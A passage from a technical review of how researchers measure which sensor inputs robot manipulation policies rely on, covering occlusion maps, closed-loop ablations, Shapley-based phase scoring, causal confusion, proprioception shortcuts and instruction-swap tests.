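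Kube and colleagues then modified Grad-CAM, the gradient method for image classifiers, to work with any output, not just a class label. The small and larger versions of Octo failed in similar ways, but the maps suggested different causes. The researchers conclude that Octo has trouble generalising to new images and connecting instructions to what the images show.

The researchers could form a separate hypothesis for each version from the maps, but not from the success rates. In this set-up, the maps are less reliable as evidence of the cause because the gradients pass through the newly trained action part, which hadn't learned the tasks well. A scattered map could therefore come from that part even if Octo's image processing worked properly. Replacing the simulated background or object with a photographic one and measuring the change in the action would help to show whether the problem lies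 in the action part or the image processing.

### Turning the scores into training

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, use the effects of hiding image regions to improve the policy. They train it in three stages:

1. They train π0.5 on 200 demonstrations of a task until it predicts the demonstrated actions well, then freeze it.
2. They mask whole camera views, blur small blocks of patches and record how much each change raises the prediction error. A small network, the gaze head, learns to predict these effects from the unaltered images.
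3. They continue training the policy with an added penalty for differences between its attention and the gaze head's map.

The relevance of a region S is the error with S hidden minus the error with the full image:

r(S) = L(image with S hidden) − L(image)

Unlike ISS, ActGaze compares the policy's output with the demonstrated action. If a reflection pulls the arm off course, hiding it changes the action, so the reflection's ISS is positive. Its relevance in ActGaze is negative because hiding it brings the action closer to the demonstrated one. Zhu and colleagues also use the same random noise to produce the action with and without the blur, which prevents the spurious difference of 1,800 in the steering example.

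Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that had to insert a straw, insert a hose, join LEGO bricks and plug in a connector, with 50 attempts per task. The success rate rose from 77.0% to 91.5% (154 to 183 of 200 attempts), a gain too large to attribute to chance. The hose task improved most, from 34 to 46 successes. In that task, a shiny metal plate surrounds the hole, and they suggest that the original policy was attending to its reflections.

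Four people marked the small areas that mattered at each stage, such as the grasping point or the opening. The share of the policy's attention on these areas also rose, from 16.3% in the original policy to 35.7%. 40.3% of the gaze head's own map, which was learned from the effects of hiding regions, fell on them. The original policy's attention was therefore a poor guide to the areas people considered relevant, and the effects of hiding regions were a better one.

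In a version without the hiding experiments, the gaze head's map became almost uniform. Training the policy's attention to match this map cut success on two tasks from 92.5% with the full method to 37.5%. Forcing attention into the wrong pattern can therefore damage a policy, but this doesn't mean that an ordinary policy's attention weights are an accurate ranking of its inputs.

ActGaze also outperformed two methods that learn from an object detector's boxes, with 87.5% success against 55.0% and 62.5%. But one of those methods learns by predicting the boxes' coordinates and the other by reconstructing the image inside them. Testing whether the hiding experiments produce better targets than the detector would require training attention on the detector's boxes with the same penalty that ActGaze uses.

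The benefit under disturbance is less certain. With extra LEGO bricks scattered around the target, the policy succeeded 15 times out of 20 instead of 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Under a strong lamp, both policies succeeded 11 times out of 20. Lighting changes how the relevant areas look as well as the background, so directing attention to those areas doesn't help much.

Zhu and colleagues caution that blur can produce unfamiliar images and that the scores inherit the original policy's biases. These biases are a serious problem when the policy has learned a shortcut. If a shadow predicts the right action in every demonstration and the policy relies on it, hiding the shadow raises the error, so ActGaze marks the shadow as relevant and trains the policy to attend to it more. Comparing the gaze map with a mask of irrelevant regions, as the Nuisance Mass Ratio does, could reveal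 this, but only if someone already knows that the shadow is irrelevant.

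## Re-running the robot with inputs removed

A single-step test, such as the Interventional Significance Score, can rank inputs differently from a closed-loop test, in which the robot acts on the altered inputs. This happens because the resulting errors grow in some tasks and are corrected in others.

### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Suppose a missing reading makes a balancing robot lean 0.01 radians too far, about half a degree. If the lean grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, it reaches 0.01 × 1.2²⁰ = 0.38 radians, or 22 degrees, after twenty steps, and the robot is falling. An arm reaching for a cup can recover from a larger error. If a missing reading sends the gripper 10 centimetres off course but the policy halves the error with each new image, only about 3 millimetres remain after five steps.

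A sensor that stays missing adds a new error at every step. With an error e per step and a growth factor g, the deviation after n steps is

dₙ = e × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

With e = 0.01, the deviation after twenty steps is 1.87 if g is 1.2 and 0.02 if g is 0.5. A single-step test gives 0.01 in both cases.

The growth factor depends on the policy as well as the robot. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which disturbances die out on their own. In the worst case, a smooth, deterministic policy that imitates an expert can still make errors that grow exponentially in such a system, because its own corrections destabilise the system. In the paper's simulations, errors grew less with diffusion policies, which refine random noise into actions, and less still when the policy carried out several actions per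 query.

A policy that resists sensor errors in a single-step test can also lose that resistance through its own motion. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained policies for simulated arms on object positions with random errors added. In the demonstrations, the person steers towards the object, so the arm's own position also indicates where the object is. The policies learned to rely partly on the arm's position and to give less weight to the noisy object reading. Malili shifted the object reading by 5 millimetres at recorded states and compared the change in the action with that of a policy trained without noise. Diffusion policies trained to pick up a can with 12 millimetres of noise responded only about 25% as strongly, which suggests that a wrong object reading would do little harm.

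In the closed-loop test, the reading stayed wrong by 10 millimetres for the whole run. In all 15 policies that met the conditions for the comparison, the gripper's aim shifted by a larger share of this error than the single-step test had indicated. In 8 of them, it shifted by at least 80% of the error. This happens because the policy steers the arm towards the wrong place, and the arm's position then agrees with the wrong reading.

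A single-step test can miss the effect of a frozen camera, because at the moment the camera freezes, the frozen image is the current image and the next action doesn't change. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) froze the wrist camera of π0.5 at the start of simulated tasks. For the first 20 steps, the arm's commanded direction matched that of an undisturbed run almost perfectly, with a median cosine similarity of 1.00. By steps 50 to 79, the similarity had fallen to −0.10, which means the directions were essentially unrelated. The policy failed in all 150 runs.

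Single-step results still carry some information. Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, covered parts of π0.5's camera images with black rectangles in 47 short simulated tasks and ran both kinds of test:

| Task and covered cameras | Rise in action error | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, a camera that doesn't show the relevant objects | 12.7% | 12.5% → 9.4% |
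| Manipulation, all but one useful camera | 158.5% | 12.5% → 2.8% |
| Navigation, both wrist cameras | 31.4% | 42.3% → 15.5% |

In manipulation, action error and success rate agree on which missing input does more harm. Across tasks, though, the drop in successes is not proportional to the rise in action error. Successes fell by nearly two thirds in navigation after a modest rise in error, and by just over three quarters in manipulation after a rise five times as large.

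Studies that compare whole policies find a similarly loose link between action error and success. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that among 50 policies, those with lower action error generally had higher success, with exceptions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites an evaluation of six versions of a robot policy in which low action error correlated only weakly with real-world success (0.308). Success in a closely matched simulation correlated much more strongly with real-world success (0.924).

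### How IMPACT-VLA scores a run

IMPACT-VLA, the method that Kim and Park developed, gives credit for the success of a whole run, much as the outcome scores of Beechey and colleagues give credit for the return. It also scores each stage of a task separately, since an arm may need one sensor to find a cup and another to set it down. For one task, it works as follows:

1. The program records a successful run with all inputs intact.
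2. It looks for points where the actions change. It divides each action channel, such as the gripper command, by its standard deviation and computes a score C for every possible cut.
3. It keeps the strongest cut in each channel if C is above 5, merges cuts that lie close together, and moves each one to the nearest policy query, because the inputs can't change between queries. The stretches between cuts are the phases.
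4. It pairs every phase with each of four inputs: the third-person camera, the wrist camera, proprioception and the instruction. A pair, such as the wrist camera in phase 2, is a block.
5. It draws a random order of the blocks, replaces all of them with uninformative inputs, and restores them one by one. After each restoration it runs the robot again from the same starting position and scores the run 1 for success or 0 for failure. A block's contribution is the change in this score when it returns.
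6. It repeats this for 128 orders and averages, which estimates each block's Shapley value.

The score for a cut is

C = √( n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) ) × | mean action before − mean action after |

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of steps on either side. If a gripper stays open for 20 steps and closed for the next 20, the two means lie two standard deviations apart and C is √10 × 2 = 6.3, enough for a cut.

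The policy receives fresh observations during each re-run, so if removing an early block leaves the gripper beside the cup, the cameras show it there in later blocks. But the phases are fixed in time. If the robot falls behind, it may still be approaching the cup when the scheduled grasping phase begins, and a block's score then mixes the two stages.

Kim and Park applied the method to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, on 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Most tasks had four or five phases, which gave 16 or 20 blocks. With 20 blocks, the 128 orders take 2,688 runs per task, while trying every combination would take over a million. In small artificial games with known Shapley values, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

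### Inputs that matter at different stages

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the highest-scoring input changed at least once between phases. In tasks about spatial relations, the wrist camera contributed strongly early on and proprioception later. In tasks with varied objects, the third-person camera gained importance towards the end, and in tasks with varied goals, the instruction contributed most clearly at the start.

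Some of these changes may be noise. The scores of 20 blocks add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.05. With 128 orders, chance typically shifts a score of that size by about 0.02. Ties were also common, and only 37 of the 92 changes in the leading input or group of tied inputs replaced it completely.

Kim and Park then checked the rankings with deletion and insertion tests on the simulated robot. The deletion test replaces the one to five top-ranked blocks and measures how much success the robot loses. The insertion test keeps only those blocks and measures how much success returns. The table gives the area under each curve, and higher is better in both columns:

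| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase, other phases intact | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Single-step change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA outperforms the single-step ranking in both tests, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The deletion test favours IMPACT-VLA because it measures the same outcome, using the same replacement inputs, as the runs that produced the scores. Leave-one-out has the same advantage, and its deletion result isn't clearly different from IMPACT-VLA's. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the robot needs could therefore use leave-one-out, which requires 21 conditions for 20 blocks.

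IMPACT-VLA did clearly better than leave-one-out at insertion, where it matters that inputs that can substitute for each other are ranked as important. But all the insertion scores are low. The robot nearly always failed with only the top five blocks intact, so those five alone are not enough for the task.

Dividing the task into phases barely improves the choice of the single most important sensor. When Kim and Park summed each input's scores over all phases and replaced the top input throughout the task, success fell by 0.948. With one score per input and no phases, replacing the top input lowered success by 0.915.

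### Success without returning to the original path

A later input can sometimes make up for an earlier loss. For pairs of blocks from different phases, Kim and Park compared how much the later block contributed when the earlier one was present and when it was missing. In about 31% of pairs, the later block contributed more when the earlier one was missing, with its average contribution rising from 0.025 to 0.082.

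Part of this rise comes from selection, because the researchers chose pairs that showed it. They therefore re-tested some of the pairs in new runs. The backup effect remained but was modest (−0.066, where zero means the blocks don't affect each other). Pairs in which each block made the other more useful showed a stronger effect (+0.182).

Kim and Park also tracked the gripper to see how the robot recovered. Among the backup pairs, the later block compensated for the lost one in 81.3% of cases, measured by success. In 62.5%, it did so without bringing the gripper back towards the original path. The arm may have grasped the object from another side, for instance. The average distance from the original path in these pairs grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres.

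Returning to the path doesn't guarantee that the later block compensated for the loss either. Among control pairs, whose blocks hardly affected each other, the later block brought the gripper back towards the path in 50% of cases but compensated for the loss in only 18.8%. Timing may explain part of the mismatch, because the comparison matches positions at the same time step and so counts a gripper that follows the original path two seconds late as having left it.

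### What replaces the missing input

Kim and Park replaced camera images with the average image for their main results, then repeated the scoring with plain grey, blurred and noisy images. The rankings from any two of these four replacements had a rank correlation of 0.734 to 0.816, and their top three blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%.

These figures may make the ranking look more robust than it is. Only the camera fillings varied. Proprioception was always replaced with its average value and the instruction with empty text, so the comparison doesn't test how the choice of filling affects that half of the blocks. None of the four fillings reproduces the sharp image from the wrong moment that a frozen camera would supply.

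Such a picture can reverse a ranking. Suh and colleagues blacked out or froze one camera after the gripper had closed and recorded how often the policy completed the task. They tested π0.5 and GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, with 150 runs per condition:

| Policy | Filling | Third-person camera replaced | Wrist camera replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Black | 66.0% | 77.3% |
| π0.5 | Frozen | 6.7% | 69.3% |
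| GR00T | Black | 72.7% | 58.0% |
| GR00T | Frozen | 9.3% | 26.0% |

GR00T depends more on the wrist camera when tested with black images, but more on the third-person camera when tested with frozen images. For π0.5 the order stays the same, but the gap between the cameras grows from 11 to 63 percentage points.

Erasing part of a camera image can hurt a policy more than blacking out the whole image. π0.5 still succeeded in 21.3% of runs when Suh and colleagues blacked out its wrist camera from the start, but in only 2.7% when they erased just the objects from the wrist image. The edited image wrongly shows an empty table, and the policy may act on that.

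They also replaced the network's internal representation of a black image with the average representation of training images, which likewise contains no current information from the camera. With the third-person camera blacked out, this raised π0.5's success from 22.7% to 64.7%. More than half of the loss from a black image was therefore caused by the blackness itself rather than by the missing camera information. The same replacement lowered GR00T's success under blackout, so it isn't neutral for every policy.

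Filling in the removed input with what the sensor would output during an expected fault avoids this problem. But no filling tested so far works across policies for measuring how much a policy needs a camera's information in general.

### Relevance through a decoder that refines its actions

IMPACT-VLA treats a whole camera as one input. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) instead ranks small patches of the image and tests the ranking both at single steps and in closed loop. The method is for VLAs whose decoder refines actions gradually. Evo-1, the VLA used in the paper, starts from 50 random actions and improves them in 32 refinement steps. At each refinement step, 50 action tokens attend to 1,025 tokens that represent the images, the instruction and the robot's state.

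Earlier methods for passing relevance through attention assume that a set of tokens attends to itself, so the table of attention weights is square, and that the network runs only once. In Evo-1's decoder the table is 50 by 1,025, and each of the 32 steps produces new ones. GRAF-VLA handles this as follows:

1. The program squares the decoder's outputs and adds them up over all refinement steps: φ = Σₜ ‖f(Zₜ, C, t)‖², where Zₜ is the partly refined actions at step t and C is the tokens they attend to.
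2. It treats each Zₜ as fixed, so that every step leads straight back to C. A single backward pass then gives the gradients for all 32 steps together.
3. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and keeps only the positive products.
4. It combines these products over the attention heads and layers, with more weight for layers that have large gradients and, in the chosen settings, for later layers.
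5. It scales the decoder's relevance to the same total at every refinement step and averages over the steps.
6. It computes a second set of scores from the vision-language network that feeds the decoder, puts both sets on a common scale, and adds them.

The final sum gives the vision-language network a weight of 0.9 and the decoder 0.1. The decoder part, which covers the refinement steps, therefore contributes little directly, although the gradients in the vision-language part also come from the decoder's output. Because the method squares the outputs, the gradient is zero wherever an output is zero, so an input that keeps an output at zero gets no relevance from it.

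GRAF-VLA also scores the instruction and the robot's state, but it scales the image and word scores separately, so comparing a patch's score with a word's can't show whether the policy relies more on the camera or on the instruction.

### One policy, two tests, opposite winners

Agrawal and colleagues compared GRAF-VLA with Action-Guided Visual Pruning (AGVP), a method designed to save computation by discarding unneeded image patches. AGVP ranks patches by the average attention they receive from the action tokens. The team adapted it to Evo-1 in two variants, one averaging attention over the early layers and the other over all layers.

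In the single-step test, the robot acted on unaltered images. The program also queried the policy with some patches masked and measured the distance between the two action sequences. On the 50 simulated tasks of the Meta-World benchmark, masking the top 40% of patches changed the actions by a distance of 19.03 with AGVP's ranking and 18.05 with GRAF-VLA's. Across masking and insertion, AGVP did slightly better at seven of the eight intermediate fractions of patches.

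In the closed-loop test, the robot acted on the masked images, and the program chose the patches anew at every query. The table gives the success rates, where lower means that the ranking found patches the policy needs:

| Benchmark and share masked | Random patches | AGVP, all layers | AGVP, early layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10% | 65.8% | 43.6% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Meta-World, 30% | 49.2% | 30.6% | 17.0% | 6.6% |
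| LIBERO, 10% | 84.5% | 54.2% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO, 30% | 80.5% | 12.8% | 1.2% | 5.2% |

On Meta-World, the robot succeeded in 47.8% of runs when it saw only the 30% of patches that GRAF-VLA ranked highest, compared with 22.8% for the better AGVP variant. The single-step test had favored AGVP.

One possible reason is that the action distance weights every change equally, whether the arm is moving through free space or closing on a handle. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites earlier work in which action error predicted success better when researchers measured it only in the critical parts of a task.

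Tuning may also explain part of GRAF-VLA's closed-loop lead and part of the contrast with the single-step test. Agrawal and colleagues chose four of GRAF-VLA's settings on each benchmark by how well its rankings did in closed-loop masking and insertion, the same kind of test used in the final comparison, but they left AGVP at its published settings. They used different random seeds for the search, which guards against fitting the settings to the particular runs in the comparison. Tuning AGVP in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from tuning.

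The LIBERO results are mixed even with this advantage. AGVP's early-layer variant identified more important patches than GRAF-VLA when the program masked 10% or 30% of them, and it also kept the success rate higher when only 30% remained visible (56.0% against 37.0%). The two methods were equal at 50% visible, and GRAF-VLA did better at 70% (86.0% against 80.8%). Agrawal and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's two camera views let the policy compensate for patches missing from one of them.

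Some of GRAF-VLA's maps also highlight image corners that have nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the vision transformers that process the images, which are known to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. The maps highlighted no corners in one Meta-World task with a very simple scene, which fits this explanation, but they haven't tested it directly.

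Their masking erases a patch's content at the network's input but leaves its token in place, so later layers can still use that token for storage. Even if masking a corner changes nothing, the policy may still depend on what the network stores there. The corners also take up places among the top-ranked patches, which may have weakened GRAF-VLA's results at small fractions on LIBERO.

### Other robots and other policies

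Kim and Park worked entirely in simulation, as did Agrawal and colleagues. In simulation, a program can reset the scene thousands of times. At one minute per run, the 2,688 runs that IMPACT-VLA needs for a five-phase task would take a real arm about 45 hours, not counting the time to put the objects back.

Simpler closed-loop tests are feasible on hardware. Suh and colleagues ran π0.5 on a real arm to place a block in a bowl, with ten runs per condition. The policy succeeded in all ten runs with both cameras working, nine with the third-person camera black, five with it frozen, and none with the wrist camera black or frozen. As in most of their simulations, the wrist camera mattered more, and a frozen image did more harm than a black one. Ten runs per condition are enough to show that the wrist camera is important here, but not to measure small differences.

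Each of the two attribution studies also used only one policy, and rankings can change with the policy. In the masking tests by Shi and colleagues, π0.5's success rate fell most when the target object was masked. OpenVLA's fell more when the robot was masked than when the target was (69 percentage points against 48, with masked areas filled in the background colour). Scores for OpenVLA-OFT or Evo-1 are therefore weak evidence about a different VLA, even on the same tasks.

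Scoring each run only as a success or a failure also leaves out much of what happens. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 mostly failed whether the wrist camera image was black or frozen from the start. But the contact force stayed above 100 newtons for five consecutive steps in 36% of the runs with the frozen image and in none of the runs with the black one. A ranking based on success alone would treat the two faults as similar, although the frozen image is much more likely to lead the robot to break something.

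## Retraining without a sensor and swapping its content

A closed-loop test removes an input from a policy that has learned to rely on it, so the success rate usually falls. If engineers remove the same input before training, the success rate sometimes rises. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explain this with an imaginary car that learns to drive from recordings of a person. The camera images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A second policy, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

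The first policy treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause, an error known as causal confusion. Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal this error, because the light and the braking occur together there too.

An importance score can't separate three properties that come apart in this example:

- A policy uses an input if changing the input changes the action.
- It needs an input if a policy trained without it does worse.
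- It obeys an input if different but valid content changes the robot's behaviour in the way that content calls for.

The first car uses the light but doesn't need it. It would brake if someone switched the light on by hand, so a high attribution score for the light would be correct. But an engineer who kept the dashboard in view because of that score would make the car worse.

### Extra inputs that made policies worse

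De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simple car simulation, the one-legged Hopper and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs. In the games, they showed that action as a number on the screen. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the extra input improved the policy's predictions on held-out demonstrations, but the policy played worse.

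They also cite driving results that other researchers obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's past positions and the other did not:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Past positions show what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions a similar case in which a policy given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Some researchers attribute such failures to covariate shift, in which the policy's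 own mistakes lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Under either explanation, low prediction error is not evidence that an extra input is worth including.

De Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy that resembles closed-loop attribution. They train a single policy with a random set of inputs hidden in each example, and give the network a signal marking which ones are hidden. They then run the policy with different sets hidden, fit a linear model that predicts the total reward from which inputs are available, and keep the inputs that raise the prediction. Because the policy was trained with missing inputs, hiding them doesn't create an unfamiliar situation, as blanking an input of an ordinary policy can. On the car simulation and Hopper, the procedure found the right inputs within tens of runs. It needs inputs that each describe a separate aspect of the scene, so for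 the games another network first had to compress the images into 30 or 50 such numbers.

### Removing proprioception from real robots

Proprioception can cause the same problem as the brake light. If all the demonstrations use the same table, the gripper's height predicts when the demonstrator closed the gripper, and the policy can learn to close it at that height instead of at the object.

*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares policies trained with and without proprioception on real robots, for tasks such as putting a pen in a holder, folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. Removing proprioception raised average success from 0% to 85% at new table heights and from 6% to 64% when the researchers moved the objects or the arms sideways. In familiar positions, both kinds of policy succeeded in at least 90% of attempts.

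The pen task shows what went wrong. The policy was π0, which the team fine-tuned on demonstrations at an 80-centimetre table. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts:

| Policy | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proprioception | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| With proprioception, height reading shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With proprioception, random errors in the height reading during training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
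| Without proprioception | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without proprioception, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row shows a content swap. At the lower table, the gripper reaches the pen 8 centimetres below its usual height. When the researchers corrected the height reading by that amount, the robot succeeded every time. The cameras had also shown the pen during the failed attempts, so the robot failed because its policy relied on the height reading.

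Removing proprioception works only if the images determine the right action. These policies output a movement of the gripper relative to its current position, so if the table and the gripper are both 8 centimetres lower, the wrist camera's image and the right movement stay the same. Policies without proprioception that output absolute positions or joint angles instead failed in every attempt at a new height or position. Outputting changes in joint angles isn't enough either, because the same change moves the gripper differently in a different posture.

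The cameras also have to show everything the task requires. With only an overhead camera, the policy without proprioception succeeded in 22% of attempts at new heights and 13% at new horizontal positions. Adding two wide-angle wrist cameras raised these figures to 98% and 58%, and removing the overhead camera then raised both to 100%. At a table height of 100 centimetres, removing the overhead camera raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The overhead view changes with table height, but the wrist cameras move with the gripper and can still get their usual view of the pen.

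Zhao, Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the table height fixed and the object positions narrow in the demonstrations, which makes the policy as likely as possible to learn the shortcut. They also tried demonstrations at heights from 75 to 84 centimetres, and the policy with proprioception still succeeded in only 11.7% of attempts at new heights. But the test heights of 72 and 90 centimetres were outside that range too, so it is unclear whether wider coverage would solve the problem. However, a policy that relies on vision alone may need more training when the robot moves to a place with a different background.

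### When proprioception helps

Proprioception can also lower success in less restricted conditions. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) varied the objects' positions and fixed only the gripper's starting position. Adding proprioception to a vision-only policy lowered success on all eight simulated tasks, and the average fell from 72.6% to 62.8%. On six real tasks, successes fell from 76 to 52 out of 120.

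To find out when the damage occurs, they ran the vision-only policy on an assembly task and let the policy with both inputs take over for ten steps at a time. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably lowered success when the arm had to locate a part and change its motion.

Their explanation is that proprioception, which consists of a few precise numbers, reduces the training error faster than images do, so the part of the network that processes images gets little training signal. They tested this by shrinking the training updates to the part that processes proprioception, especially at moments when the robot's motion was likely to change. With the same demonstrations and inputs, this raised the average of the policy with both inputs from 62.8% to 80.7%, and it beat the vision-only policy on all eight tasks. The result of a retraining comparison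 therefore depends on both how useful the sensor's information is and how well the training method uses it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues, whose 2026 study insisted on retraining for every comparison, found that proprioception mostly helps. They trained versions of π0.5 for simulated kitchen tasks and varied how the readings entered the network. On 45 single-stage tasks, success was 54.6% without proprioception and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it. Only the largest of these gains was clearly distinguishable from chance. On 20 tasks with two or three stages, the results were:

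| Proprioceptive input | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4% |
| Current reading, depending on where it enters the network | 25.8% to 34.4% |
| Current reading, copied eight times | 30.8% |
| Eight most recent readings, fed to the part that generates actions | 39.0% |

Comparing the last two rows shows that the gain came from how the readings changed over time, not from the additional space in the network. The same kind of history harmed the driving policies. Perhaps it helped here because a single image doesn't always show which steps of a long task the robot has completed. However, long histories sharply reduced success on tasks that require precision, such as turning knobs.

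The test conditions explain part of the disagreement. The kitchen simulations varied the scenes and the robot's initial position, and the tests used new episodes of tasks that the policies had been trained on. In the pen task, the link between gripper height and action that held in training broke at the new table heights. This difference doesn't explain the losses that Lu and colleagues measured under familiar conditions, which may come from the gripper's fixed starting position or from the training method. Network size is a less likely reason, because proprioception also lowered success when they fine-tuned the general-purpose model Octo.

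### A starting pose that selects the hand

Engineers can sometimes remove a shortcut without removing the sensor that carries it. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, trained versions of GR00T to make a simulated humanoid pick up an apple with either hand. In an early set of 306 demonstrations, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on its left and another when it was on its right, so the policy could choose a hand from the pose alone. A later set of 304 demonstrations paired each of eight starting poses with apples on both sides. Average success from six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for the policy without wrist cameras, and from 14.2% to 72.5% for the policy with them. Some of this gain may come from the greater variety of poses rather than from breaking the link between pose and apple.

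In one test pose, the robot still often reached with its right hand for an apple on its left. Jung and Park swapped the angles of two right-arm joints between this pose and a similar one without the problem. Right-hand attempts fell from 7 of 8 to 0 of 4 in the problem pose and rose from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7 in the other. Swapping two different joints as a control left the behaviour almost unchanged. But those joints differed by less than 0.39 radians between the poses, compared with more than 1.2 for the first two, so the control also involved a smaller change.

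The swap shows that the arm's pose determines which hand the policy uses, but not which sensor the effect comes through, because moving the arm changed both the joint readings and the camera images. Masking the right wrist camera reduced right-hand attempts from 97.1% to 40.5%, so part of the effect comes through that camera's images.

A sensor's value also depends on the robot's starting pose. Training with the wrist cameras raised average success over 17 starting poses from 61.5% to 76.8%, but lowered it from 85% to 60% in the problem pose.

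### Instructions that policies use but don't obey

Someone who asks a robot for the barbecue sauce expects it to obey, and blanking the instruction can't show whether it does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, left each scene unchanged and replaced the object named in the instruction with another visible object within reach. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table shows how often the robot went for each object:

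| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots usually completed the task with the wrong object. With GR00T, the real robot did this in 90.8% of attempts, so grasping was not the problem.

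The policies did use the instruction. On the same group of simulated tasks, replacing it with an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success rate from 98.2% to 64.9%, while replacing only the object names with random nouns lowered it to 96.6%. A deletion test that substitutes unrelated sentences would therefore rank the instruction as fairly important, even though the robot hardly responds to the object names, which matter most.

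Jiang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify the requested object from the networks' internal representations of the instruction, and it was almost always right. This shows that the object's name is not lost in those parts of the networks. It is weaker evidence that the policies understand the request, because the representations are computed from the words that name the object.

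An attribution of the actions would not have revealed the problem either. Jiang and colleagues computed each input's contribution through attention, using the value vectors as well as the attention weights. The instruction's share for π0.5 was between 25.6% and 27.9% on the LIBERO tasks, yet the robot went for the requested object in only 13.0% of trials.

This is probably because many data sets pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn what to do from the scene alone. But in LIBERO's Goal tasks, the same objects in the same layout serve several goals, and replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence reduced success to between 4.0% and 12.0% for all four policies. Policies seem to rely on the instruction when nothing else in the training data identifies the task. Jiang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the instruction's representation depend more on the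 scene and less on the object, but they don't claim that this shift causes the failures.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar pattern in OpenVLA-OFT. On tasks with varied objects, the policy did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When both the instruction and the goal were changed to a different object, success fell almost to zero. A policy can therefore succeed without an instruction because it ignores the instruction even when it has one.

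### Changing the surroundings one factor at a time

Most features that matter to a robot's success aren't separate inputs. Lighting and camera position, for example, affect every pixel at once, so no sensor ranking can contain an entry for them. Fei and colleagues tested such features by changing one of seven factors at a time in LIBERO's simulated tasks and running ten models on the results. These are the falls in success in percentage points, averaged over the models:

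| Factor | What changes | Average fall | Range over the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Position and direction of the third-person camera | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Starting pose | The arm's initial joint angles | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise | Blur and other distortions | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a new place for the target | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 | 6 to 72 |
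| Wording | A rewritten instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background | Textures of the walls, floor or table | 23 | 3 to 65 |

The order of the factors depends on how large each change is, much as a ranking by gradients depends on units. The camera could move to twice its usual distance or swing by up to 75 degrees around the scene, and there is no way to tell what change of wallpaper would be equally large. The top two factors are far enough above the rest to be clear weaknesses of these models, but the small gaps at the bottom mean little. The ranges also show that an average says little about any one model. Four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA, which gives that family extra weight in the average.

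A low rank doesn't always mean that a policy is robust to that factor, as the results with blank instructions show for wording. The figure for layout combines two different results. For five of the models, adding unfamiliar objects hardly lowered success, but moving the target lowered it considerably. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models remember where the target usually is. If so, a saliency map centred on the target in the standard scene could look sensible even though the policy had learned the target's usual location instead of learning to recognise the object.

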